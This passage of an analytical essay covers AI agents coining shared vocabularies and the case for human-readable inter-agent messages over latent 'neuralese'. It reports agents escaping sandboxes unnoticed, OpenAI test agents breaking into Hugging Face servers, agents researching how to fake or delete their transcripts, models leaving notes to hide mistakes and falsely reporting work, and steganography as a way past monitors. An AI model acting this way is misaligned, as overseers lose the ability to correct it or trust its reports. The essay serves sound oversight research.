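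The mixed town also produced "cold read", which its agents used more often than the GPT agents used "clean null" or the Claude agents used "name-first". These are raw counts, so the difference may only reflect how many messages each town wrote. Even so, agents running different models can share a term, which agrees with the GlossoGen finding that weaker models can learn a language that stronger ones created.

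### How a group settles on a word

A group can arrive at a convention without anyone planning it. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for an object. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of the names it has heard, and one agent in each pair says a name from its list. If the other agent doesn't have that name, it adds the name to its own list. If it does have it, both agents delete every other name from their lists. Names that succeed by chance early on become more likely to succeed again, until the whole group uses one name.

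Baronchelli and colleagues have studied the game since 2006, first with simple programs and later with people and language models. In the human version, pairs of players earned a reward if they gave a face the same name. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when each player met only a few others.

*Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, University of London, describes the version with language models. In each game, two agents each picked a name and received a reward if the names matched. If not, they received a penalty and saw each other's choice. The agents remembered only their own recent games and did not know that they belonged to a larger group, yet shared names emerged. Groups also came to prefer certain names, and the researchers could not trace these preferences to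 individual agents, so testing a single agent may not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

In their newer game with featureless objects, described in the first section, agents in the same group used the same word 63% of the time, so even these small groups had not completely settled on a vocabulary after many rounds. Agents in different groups used the same word only 16% of the time, so an agent that moved to another group would usually use a different word from its new partner.

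### Names in 2.56 million messages

The naming game explicitly rewards agents for matching, but most agents in practical use have no such reward. Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, therefore looked for coined names in settings where naming was not the task. They followed names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The towns appear to be Emergence's, since each has ten agents and one town used "clean null". The study therefore analyzes those towns more systematically but does not independently replicate the earlier findings from them.

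In every setting, agents coined many names but shared few of them. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest close to the agent that coined it. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names spread more often. This is consistent with pressure for efficiency, but it is only an association, since nobody experimentally varied the length of names.

Most of the names that spread across a town within hours referred to tools and proposals. When the agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed. These cases suggest agents adopt names when they need to refer repeatedly to something new.

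Some names also became part of the software. Baronchelli explains that agents could write new tools and put them to a vote in their town. Once a tool had been approved, everyone in the town could run it by giving its name. Of the 50 tools made in this way, 29 had at least eight of a town's ten agents as users. A tool's name has a firmer meaning than most slang because it always runs the same program, and anyone unsure of the meaning can read the code.

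In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared message board. Baronchelli reports that one agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another gave that name to a system for logging resets. Agents also used the ordinary words HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared infrastructure.

### Learning a word, copying it or arriving with it

Moltbook is the largest natural setting in the study, but the causes of shared language are harder to identify there. Two agents in the same forum may both use a term because one learned it from the other, or because they joined out of a shared interest and already had similar vocabularies. In both cases, agents close to the term's coiner would use it more than others, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the link between exposure and adoption.

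Comparing an account's writing before and after it encounters a word would help show whether agents pick up words from one another, especially with similar accounts that never encountered the word as a control. The comparison could still mislead, because people can change an agent's instructions at any time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports interviews with Moltbook users, who varied widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. One built an agent around affordability, another gave his a theoretical framework from his professional work, and a third considered using an agent as a brand ambassador. An agent's unusual term could therefore have come from its owner, and agents running the same model might also coin the same term independently.

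Some names on Moltbook do last. About half of the widely adopted names from the site's first two weeks appeared again in April 2026 or later, according to Baronchelli. But a name can return with a different meaning, as slang often does among people.

Copying can also spread a word that has no practical advantage. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied the usernames agents chose when editing a wiki. The agents had no instructions about what to call themselves, and they built names from capitalized pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 and Sector61ScoutJan12. Of these pieces, 94% had already appeared in an earlier name.

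Newcomers used each common piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers included it in theirs. When the researchers estimated the influence of recent and older names together, the last thirty had a coefficient of 0.83 and the thirty before them had 0.19, so pieces gained and lost popularity quickly.

A simple model reproduces this pattern without accounting for how useful each piece is. Each newcomer chooses three pieces, copying each one from the last thirty names with probability 1 − *ε* or inventing it with probability *ε*. If *ε* is 6%, about 83% of names would contain no new piece. The same model describes changes in the popularity of human first names.

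Some of the apparent copying could have other causes. "Sep" was among the eight most common pieces, and agents that put the date in their usernames would all write "Sep" in September without looking at anyone else's. Usernames are also a special case, because a poor username has no effect on an agent's work, unlike a poor abbreviation in a rescue. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every popular expression as an improvement on English. "Cold read" may have spread because the town needed a short term for an independent check or because agents kept seeing it, and we can't tell which from the number of uses.

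### English as a starting point

On the whole, these studies support the claim that English is native to language models because of their training. Agents in the towns made their slang largely out of English words, even when they used those words strangely. Agents that had to name featureless objects called them "red" and "green". The language in the Qwen and Mistral towns stayed readable for more than two weeks, though the agents had no instruction to keep it that way. However, the towns surrounded their agents with human language, including news, tool descriptions and a written constitution, and reading English all day gave the agents a reason to write it beyond their training.

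GlossoGen gives more support to the compatibility-layer view. When time was short and the agents could confer, strong models moved so far from English that people could not understand them, which suggests that everyday English was not the best medium for the task. But people also abandon everyday English when they repeat a task under pressure. Pilots and surgical teams have their own clipped phrases, and this doesn't mean English is foreign to them. A flexible language lets its users build a specialized one on top of it. The GlossoGen languages may have gone well beyond this kind of jargon, which could be tested by measuring how long people take to learn them.

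These agents could only send text, so the changes they made to it show which kinds of text worked better for them or caught on, but not whether they would have chosen text over hidden states. Testing that would take an experiment in which agents can send either.

Drift also weakens the argument for English as a common language, because outsiders may not understand a team's private vocabulary. Agents could avoid this by switching between styles, as people do when they drop their jargon after work. For example, a planner could write "pay r3" to its coder and a full sentence to the bank. *When LLMs Develop Languages* interprets its system's choice among notations as this kind of switching.

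To do that, an agent has to recognize which of its expressions are local. This is easy with "r3" or "slowbank", but harder with a word like "clean", which looks the same in both styles. Cemri and colleagues found that agents often fail to work out what information others need, and a changed meaning is easy to overlook. The coder may tell the bank's agent that the payment code is clean when only the refund tests have passed. Neither the bank's agent nor a person checking the log would have a reason to ask what "clean" meant.

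## Human legibility as a functional requirement

A misleading word in a log does harm only if somebody relies on the log. Under the compatibility-layer view, serving such readers is a burden, and Zhou and colleagues would keep English for them only as a debugging interface. Another view is that human readability is a functional requirement for a team of agents, just as working code is. A medium that people could not read would then be worse, even if the agents coordinated better in it.

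### Requirements, preferences and by-products

A functional requirement is a property without which a system fails at its purpose, though software engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the tasks a program must perform. The owner of the online shop might like the planner and the coder to be polite to each other, but the payment code would work just as well if they weren't, so politeness is only a preference. The readability of messages between agents began as a by-product of training. Nobody asked for it, but models that learn from human text write text that people can read.

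People may come to depend on being able to read agents' messages, even if that readability is a by-product, much as pedestrians came to depend on engine noise. Nobody designed petrol engines to warn pedestrians, but when quiet electric cars arrived, regulators in the European Union and the United States made carmakers add a sound at low speeds. Developers who treat readability as a by-product may lose it without noticing, and those who treat it as a preference can trade it for speed. If it is a requirement, they have to test for it and can't count a faster system that lacks it as an improvement.

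Whether human legibility is required depends on what the agents are for. Three agents that answer quiz questions for a benchmark have done their job if the answers are right. The shop's agents handle customers' money, so the owner has to be able to explain and reverse what they do.

### Readable, understandable and faithful messages

A message is readable if a person can make out its words. Prose and JSON are readable, unlike a KV cache. A message is understandable if a competent person can also work out what the words mean to the agents. "Payments.py is clean" is readable, but not understandable to someone who doesn't know that "clean" covers only the refund tests. A message is faithful if it matches what the sender did, knows or intends. "I have added the retry" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if the coder has added nothing.

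A message is legible if a competent person can learn from it what it will lead its receiver to do. It must be readable and understandable, but it need not be faithful. If the coder falsely tells a testing agent that the retry is in place, anyone who reads the message can predict that the tester will look for the retry code, even though the code doesn't exist. When text is the only channel between the two agents, the message contains everything the tester receives from the coder, whether or not it is true. A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to the model's answer, because the model may reach that answer through steps it never writes down.

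### Why people need to notice and correct what agents do

The argument that legibility is a requirement has four premises:

- People must be able to notice and correct what groups of agents do.
- Messages show things that actions alone do not.
- People can learn those things from messages in human language.
- No other method yet does this as well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, argues for oversight on practical grounds. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended and cites incidents in which agents did not, including one during the institute's own testing. People therefore need to track what agents do while they run, and to find out afterwards what went wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can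 tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorized actions.

People will often read the agents' messages to solve more ordinary problems than catching a dangerous agent. A developer whose payment code fails has to find out whether the planner gave a bad instruction or the coder misread a good one. An auditor may have to confirm that nobody approved a refund without checking the order. If the coder deletes customer records, the shop and the companies that built the two agents will want to know whether the planner told it to, because liability may depend on it. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person should be able to take over from an agent, which is impossible if that person can't understand the exchanges so far.

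Perhaps people don't need to follow agents' conversations if they can verify what the agents produce. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, because people can test the compiler and the programs it compiles. Similarly, nobody has to read the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's mathematical project to check the result.

But agents choose how to do their work, unlike a compiler, which carries out one specified job. Checking their output doesn't cover what they did along the way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A perfect test score would not have revealed the break-in. The objection holds for agents that can't reach anything outside their environment and whose output a program can fully check. For other agents, the need for oversight grows with what they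 can spend, change or delete.

### What messages show that actions do not

An action log might show that a coding agent deleted a database table. Its earlier messages with a planning agent might show that the planner had asked for the deletion, that both agents thought the table was a duplicate, or that they had discussed who would notice. Messages also come before the actions they lead to, so a monitor that reads them has a chance to step in. When several agents work together, each one's actions can look harmless, while the plan that connects them appears only in their messages.

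AISI's tests show how much a monitor can miss when it checks a model's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all rounds, so about one round in six ended in an unnoticed escape.

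In tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The figures show a weakness in monitoring actions, but not how many of the escapes a monitor with access to text would have caught.

Investigators have relied on text to learn what AI agents did. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined roughly 1,300 raw reasoning transcripts to work out what had happened at Hugging Face. According to Baronchelli, the agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized message board where they coined RESETWATCH. Because the transcripts record reasoning rather than messages, METR's work is more direct evidence for keeping text readable in general than for keeping messages readable.

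Text can also mislead its readers. Cemri and colleagues found that agents often report work they haven't done. Baronchelli recounts that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI found some models had left instructions for their future selves to cover up mistakes. People who trust such records may end up worse informed than if they had never read them.

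The OpenAI case also shows why the records are still worth having. An instruction to hide a mistake has to be clear enough for the model's next run to follow, and OpenAI's staff could understand it too. Similarly, two agents that coordinate in text can deceive the people who read the log, but they still have to tell each other enough to act on.

Omission is therefore a greater handicap in messages than in reasoning. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute gives no figures on how common this is in ordinary use. An agent that left its plan out of its messages in the same way would have to carry it out alone, because its partner would not know about it.

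Agents could get around a monitor with steganography, hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. They would need to share a code that the monitor does not know. Copies of one model might share such a code without agreeing on it, although GPT-5.2 was inconsistent even about what a single light meant in the Cat and Dog game.

Because of these risks, people should compare messages with a record that the agents can't alter. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends controls outside the model that monitor consequential activity and preserve "independently verifiable records". This record would show that the coder never added the retry, and the message would show what the tester believed when it approved the release.

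### Private meanings and too much text

If enough words take on private meanings, as "clean null" did, English becomes illegible while still looking normal. People also differ more than they realize in what they mean by ordinary words. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. People can still converse because the differences seldom matter and they can ask when they do. Legibility likewise requires only that a reader can find out what the agents mean when it affects what they do. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions. This works well for a result code like CLEAN_NULL, because the tool's program defines it, but less well for a word like "clean" in a conversation that nobody has a reason to check. A team could keep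 a glossary, but someone would have to check it against how the agents use the words.

The amount of text is a harder problem. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tells Eadicicco that following the logs of many agents could feel like monitoring a thousand people all talking out loud. Xie and Alanwar give the average reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about six working weeks to read the 70,000 items on the Hugging Face agents' board if the items averaged 50 words. At the same average length, the messages from OpenAI's mathematical project would take nearly five working years.

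In practice, machines do most of the reading. AISI describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. If a machine is the main reader, why should the messages be in a form that suits people?

Almost any language model can read English, so when agents write to each other in English, the monitor can come from a different developer than the agents do. A monitor for latent messages has to learn one model's internal states, and that model's developer may be the only party able to train it. English also lets people check the monitor. When it raises an alarm, it can identify the sentence responsible, and a person can read that sentence and decide whether the alarm was justified. People can also read a random sample of the messages that caused no alarm. With latent messages, they would have to trust the monitor in both cases unless they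 had a reliable way to translate the messages.

### How far people can trust a translation of internal states

The natural language autoencoders described earlier, which pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, are an attempt at such a translation. If the verbalizer were reliable, agents could send one another vectors while people read its descriptions of them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows why good reconstruction does not establish this. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

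`J = E[1 − cos(R(z), h)]`

Here *h* is the hidden state, *z* is the verbalizer's description, *R(z)* is the vector the reconstructor produces from *z*, and *E* is an average over hidden states and descriptions. When *h* and *R(z)* point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and *J* is 0.

If the verbalizer swapped the words "refund" and "payment" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the vector, *J* would stay the same. But a person reading the description would think the planner was about to change the refund code when it was about to change the payment code. Denamganaï proves that, in general, no reconstruction score can detect such a change in what words mean.

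Descriptions can also be nonsense even when the reconstruction score is high. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder with implausible descriptions. It reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as the standard version, but judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

To measure what a reader can learn, Denamganaï used the released autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on 96 and 93 real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and then produced false versions by changing one or two claims. Monitors had to rank the true account above the false ones, using either the autoencoder's description of a hidden state or the transcript of the conversation. The score, called the monitorability gain, corrects for how well a monitor does with evidence from the wrong conversation:

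`gain = (score with the right evidence − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)`

A gain of 0% means that the evidence didn't help, and 100% means that it led to a perfect ranking.

The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation. For Qwen, monitors gained 58 to 74% when they only had to match an account to its conversation. But a language model acting as the monitor gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had to distinguish the true account from similar false ones. With the transcript, the same monitor gained 92 to 100%. A person reading such a translation of the planner's state might learn that it concerned payments and retries, but not whether refunds were included.

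Two other ways of turning hidden states into text did little better. The logit lens, which lists the tokens a hidden state would favor if it came from the model's last layer, produced a gain of at most 7%. An activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states, produced a gain of 19%.

These tests concern facts that are already in the transcript, so an overseer could read them there. A translation would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing. Denamganaï ran the model with and without a hint in the prompt to test for one such fact, whether the hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could detect the hint's influence, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

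The information was therefore in the hidden state, and the translation left it out. Better translators may fix this, since the tests covered only single hidden states from two fairly small models. A latent message usually contains many vectors, which could give a translator more information or more chances for error. For now, probes are more dependable when people know in advance what to look for. The shop could train one to detect messages about refunds. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and investigators often don't know what they are looking for until they read it.

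### What a trained link can change

The trained component that converts latent messages between different models can affect safety in unintended ways. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected language models through small links trained only on harmless data and left the models themselves unchanged. They then gave harmful requests to teams connected by these links and to equivalent teams that communicated in text, and scored each team's compliance from 0 to 100.

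Across three arrangements of agents, the text teams averaged 3 to 13 and the latent teams 21 to 32. But the latent teams used 30 to 53% fewer tokens, took 20 to 60% less time, and were more accurate in five of six comparisons on mathematics and science questions.

Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the links for getting questions answered but not for preserving refusals. In the two-agent team, the receiver's probability of beginning with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the link. Tampering with the links' training raised compliance much further. The researchers could also repair the links by retraining them for safer behavior, again without changing the agents.

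This is not quite evidence that people need to be able to read agents' messages, because better training might make links as safe as text, and the researchers found the problem by testing what the teams did rather than by reading messages. But testing each agent alone would have missed the problem, because neither agent had changed. A log of vectors would not have shown a person that the receiver had become less likely to refuse, either. A company that adopts latent links has to retest the whole team whenever it retrains a link.

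Even if no other method works as well as reading text, that text is also becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. According to Eadicicco, OpenAI expects to lose confidence in its ability to detect misaligned behavior if the trend continues.

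As more of agents' reasoning becomes hidden, their messages to each other make up a larger share of what people can still read. But an agent that can work out more by itself may also have less to tell a partner. The premise probably holds today, but it could fail if translation improves or if the messages come to contain too little to be worth reading.

### Who would forbid unreadable messages and who would allow them

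Microsoft has taken the firmest public position. In November 2025, Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reported AI chief Mustafa Suleyman's view that people must be able to control models in language they understand. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, bars them from hiding their reasoning. Scribner adds that the draft prohibits neuralese for reasoning and for communicating with other AI systems.

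The reason in the draft code, which Baronchelli quotes, is that "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". This is slightly too strong, because some forms of oversight work even on agents that nobody understands. Microsoft's December report also recommends giving every agent an identity, an accountable owner and limited permissions, and giving high-consequence systems an external "safety brake" that can pause or terminate them. But people still need to know when to use the brake, and readable messages help with that. The report accordingly makes the ability to monitor advanced agents a condition for giving them more autonomy in AI research and development.

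Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in December that the matter was urgent because agents were already talking in a language of their own. Scribner notes that Smith did not name any of these agents or say how common they are, and that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments. The case for a rule is therefore mostly preventive, but a rule is easier to introduce before companies have built products on latent messages.

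Some researchers' concerns point towards a similar rule. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, tells Eadicicco that an investigator might one day open the records and find "numbers everywhere". *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, treats neuralese as the point at which people lose the ability to oversee AI. Schmidt Sciences shares the worry but is also looking for tools to analyze the languages agents develop. Such tools might allow oversight without a ban.

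Others would allow latent messages in some settings, as Liu's survey does for closely coupled agents. Xie and Alanwar go further and argue against a human-paced code, citing rates of about 39 bits per second for speech and about 10 for all human behavior together. That is a fair point about what agents need, but the legibility requirement comes from the people who answer for them. Xie and Alanwar concede that their approach reduces auditability, so they and Microsoft disagree about whether that loss is acceptable.

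A ban on neuralese would need a clear boundary. Companies that run language models already store and reuse KV caches to avoid repeated computation, so a cache that the planner and coder share might count as ordinary memory or as an unreadable message. A ban on unreadable signals would not cover "clean null", since anyone can read the words. A rule based on legibility would apply the same test to both cases, which is whether a competent person can find out what the receiver will do.

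If latent teams really are 20 to 60% faster, a company that requires its agents to communicate in text has slower products than a competitor that doesn't. Microsoft's code applies only to Microsoft's models. For a requirement to hold across the industry, customers, insurers or governments would have to insist on it.

### A latent channel with a readable summary

As a compromise, agents could exchange latent messages and write a short summary for people. The planner could send the coder its KV cache and write in the log, "Asked for up to three retries on the payment call, refunds excluded." The agents would keep most of the speed of latent communication, and the owner would have something to read.

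The coder acted on the cache, not the summary, so the summary could omit a detail that changed the coder's work, or be wrong altogether, without affecting what the coder did. A mistake in an ordinary text message tends to show up in what the receiver does, but a mistake in a separate summary affects only the people who read it. Having a translator write the summary from the cache wouldn't solve this, because translations can leave out what caused a decision, as they did with the hints.

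How much this matters depends on what people need the summary for:

| Use | What the person has to find out | Whether a separate summary is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over from an agent | Where the work stands | Usually |
| Settling liability | What one party told the other | If both parties have agreed that the text is binding |
| Debugging a handoff | What the receiver actually got | Not if the error was in the latent message |
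| Stopping a harmful action | What the receiver is about to do | Only if it contains whatever the receiver acts on |

Contracts written in two languages often name one version as binding. Two companies could likewise agree that the English version of their agents' messages is binding if it conflicts with another version. This would settle who has to pay for any resulting damage, but it would not prevent the damage.

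Developers can check a summary by giving it to a second copy of the coder that doesn't receive the cache. If the two copies make different changes, the summary left out important information. If they make the same changes every time, the cache only saved computation, and the summary is a fair record of the handoff. The compromise is weakest when the cache improves the coder's decisions by carrying information that the summary lacks.

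In a stricter version, the planner could pass on background information as a cache but would have to request any consequential action in words. Software outside both agents could block the coder from changing the refund code unless the planner had requested the change in a text message. Anthropic's coding teams already handle shutdowns and plan approvals in a similar way. The coder might still choose its changes for reasons that nobody can read, but it could edit only the parts of the shop's code covered by those requests.

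## Tests that would tell a native protocol from a human-facing one

A protocol is human-facing if it takes the form it does because people need to read it. People may have good reason to insist on readable messages even if another medium suits the agents better. Which medium suits the agents is a separate question, and experiments could answer much of it.

### What current use and higher scores leave open

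We can't learn much from agents' use of English, because developers built them to write text and gave them English instructions and tools. It is also hard to interpret a latent system's higher score than a text team's, because training, computation and content usually change along with the medium. For instance, the receiver in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* learns partly by imitating the outputs that a written plan produces, so the latent channel in effect learns from English. A text team gets no such training. LatentMAS adds computation steps that produce no text and also passes on the sender's prompt.

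Changing only the content of a message can change results a great deal. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) compared text messages that gave only the sender's answer with text messages that included its full reasoning. On medical exam questions, the full reasoning made Qwen3-4B receivers 41 points more likely to correct a wrong answer, but 38 points less likely to keep a right one. On all four benchmarks, the average of the two effects was too small to distinguish from zero. A latent system could therefore look better or worse than text depending on what the researchers include in the text messages.

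Each of the five tests below changes fewer things at once.

| Test | Sense of "native" | Prediction if English is a compatibility layer | Prediction if English is the native medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the human reader and offer a choice of channels | Agents settle on it when free to choose | Agents leave English once they have tried the alternatives | Agents keep using English |
| Paraphrase the messages | Agents learned from it | Agents left to themselves adopt private meanings, so paraphrases do harm | Paraphrases make little difference |
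| Use a receiver from another developer | Agents compute in it | Latent messages win between copies, and English wins between strangers | English does well with both |
| Train from the same start and change only the medium | Agents coordinate best in it | Vectors or altered text beat ordinary English | Ordinary English does at least as well |
| Put a person in one agent's place | Agents learned from it | The person can't follow agents that have long worked without readers | The person can still follow them |

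Only the training comparison directly tests the claim that agents would coordinate better in another medium, so the other tests can disagree with it.

### Removing the reader and offering a choice

The researchers would tell the shop's agents that nobody will read their messages, and make this true by deleting the logs. The agents would have a text channel and a latent channel, and enough practice jobs to learn what each channel can do. The reward would depend only on the finished work. The researchers would then count how often the agents use each channel.

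Habit could easily determine which channel the agents choose. A language model has had extensive practice at writing text and probably none at sending vectors, so an early preference for English would show only familiarity. A hint in the prompt could bias the choice the other way, as it did for the GibberLink agents, whose developers had told them to switch. Agents may also favor the channel that uses fewer resources. For example, if text is slower, they may abandon it to meet a deadline even though they understand it better.

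*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) runs part of this test. It gave groups of five agents, each with its own objective, a message board without telling them to use it. Among OpenAI's models, the average number of messages per run rose with ability, from zero for Luna to about 7 for Terra, 28 for Sol and 35 for Astra. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because Argon sent about 29 messages, while Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which performed only slightly worse than Argon when working alone, sent about 5 each. The agents could choose whether to communicate, but they couldn't choose the medium. Adding a latent channel to the same setup would come close to the full test.

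### Paraphrasing the messages

In this test, another model rewrites each message before the coder sees it, keeping the meaning a person would take from it. "Retry it up to three times" might become "If it fails, make no more than three further attempts." If the coder relies on ordinary English, it should perform just as well on the rewritten messages. If the agents have given "clean" a private meaning, a rewrite such as "free of errors" would lose that meaning, and performance should fall.

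The closest experiments paraphrase a model's written reasoning rather than messages between agents. An early one, Anthropic's *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, found that the benefit of written reasoning did not seem to come from its particular phrasing.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a larger test of whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored information in the style of its reasoning, for example by using a numbered list in one case and bullets in another. The researchers took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, and trained the base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. Accuracy on competition problems differed by only about 1.4 points. One of the researchers assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any hidden code, which would limit the code's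 contribution to about 7 points, compared with more than 50 for written reasoning as a whole.

That is good evidence against a hidden code in those problems, but the model could adapt to the paraphrases because it trained on them. A coder that suddenly receives rewritten messages wouldn't have that chance. Performance fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning while the model was still writing it, which is closer to the test proposed here. They suspect that cutting the text into chunks caused some of the drop.

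Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the idea into a score. (This is a third Liu, unconnected with the survey.) They take the probability that a model gives its original answer after its own reasoning, *p_orig*, and after a paraphrase, *p_para*, and compute

`(log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)`

A score near 0 means the wording made no difference, and a score near −1 means the paraphrase made the answer very improbable. To check that the score can detect a code, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples per task in which a fixed codebook had replaced numerals and key words. They report that their measures distinguish this model from healthy models. Paraphrasing with a second model gave similar scores.

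The formula exaggerates small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 scores about −0.50, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 scores only −0.14. For agents' messages, the change in the share of jobs completed would be easier to interpret. The codebook check is still worth copying, because a paraphrase test that has never detected a known code can't show that agents aren't using one.

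Performance can also fall because agents are brittle to paraphrase. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) studied small agents trained on household tasks with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter agents could match nearly 80% of paraphrased object names to the originals, yet they typically completed fewer than 20% of tasks when the instructions used the paraphrased names. Testing a new pair of agents with no shared history would show how much of a fall comes from this brittleness.

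Sometimes the surrounding software is at fault. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), rewording requests didn't change the agent's results when it worked from the raw transcript, but lowered them when a program matched each request to a list of steps. Nearly all the mismatches came from a single rewording, in which "the major equipment acquisition" replaced "place the main equipment order".

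A paraphrase may improve the text. In Tran and Kiela's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.1% on the original questions, 35.8% when they were completely reworded, and 32.6% after light automatic edits.

### Changing the receiver

In this test, the planner sends its messages to a coder model from another developer. Both views can accept that this change should degrade latent messages more than English ones. They disagree about what happens when the planner and coder are copies of the same model, so the experiment needs to include that pairing too.

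Suppose researchers give the shop's team 100 payment faults under each of four conditions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Medium | Receiver is a copy of the sender | Receiver is another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 fixed | 76 fixed |
| Latent messages | 88 fixed | 30 fixed |

A test using only copies would favor latent messages by 8 faults, while a test using only strangers would favor English by 46. The new coder does nearly as well as the old one in English, so most of the 58-fault drop in the latent row must come from the medium. In this example, the compatibility-layer view is right about copies, but strangers still need English.

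The best single medium depends on the share *s* of handoffs that go to strangers. The team fixes 80 − 4*s* faults per 100 with English and 88 − 58*s* with latent messages. English is therefore better when *s* is above about 0.15, unless the planner can use latent messages with copies and English with strangers.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) measured the latent row with small networks that developed their own codes in 25 separate training runs. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the partner they had trained with and 14.4% with a partner from another run. Attempts to align the codes left at least 77% of the gap. The size of the training group may matter, since *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) found that larger populations produced sketches that other groups understood better.

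For the English row, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave reasoning written by three models (the writers) to four weaker models (the readers). (This is not the Cheng who audited LatentMAS.) One reader, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 15.6% of the AIME competition mathematics problems alone, while the writers solved 70 to 84%. With the complete reasoning, the readers came on average within 0.17 points of the writers on AIME, 0.46 on a test of professional knowledge and 3.63 on logic puzzles.

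Much of this could be copying, because complete reasoning usually contains the answer. When Cheng and colleagues revealed the AIME reasoning bit by bit and made the reader answer at once, 94.5% of first correct answers came after the solution appeared in the text. When the reader could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the solution appeared, though the reader could have solved some of those problems without help. In the shop, the planner's message should therefore describe the fault but leave out the finished patch.

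A receiver that fails because it is weak can also be mistaken for one unfamiliar with the sender's protocol. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave reasoning from OpenAI's Astra to other models. Strong models nearly matched Astra's accuracy on mathematics problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell furthest short. Nano and Astra have the same developer, so the receiver's ability seems to have mattered more than who built it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures legibility to weaker models as a separate property, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models.

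Conversation adds further difficulties. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move, using any text format they liked. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps, so running the same model does not guarantee that two agents will understand each other. In one game between two Grok 3 agents, one gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

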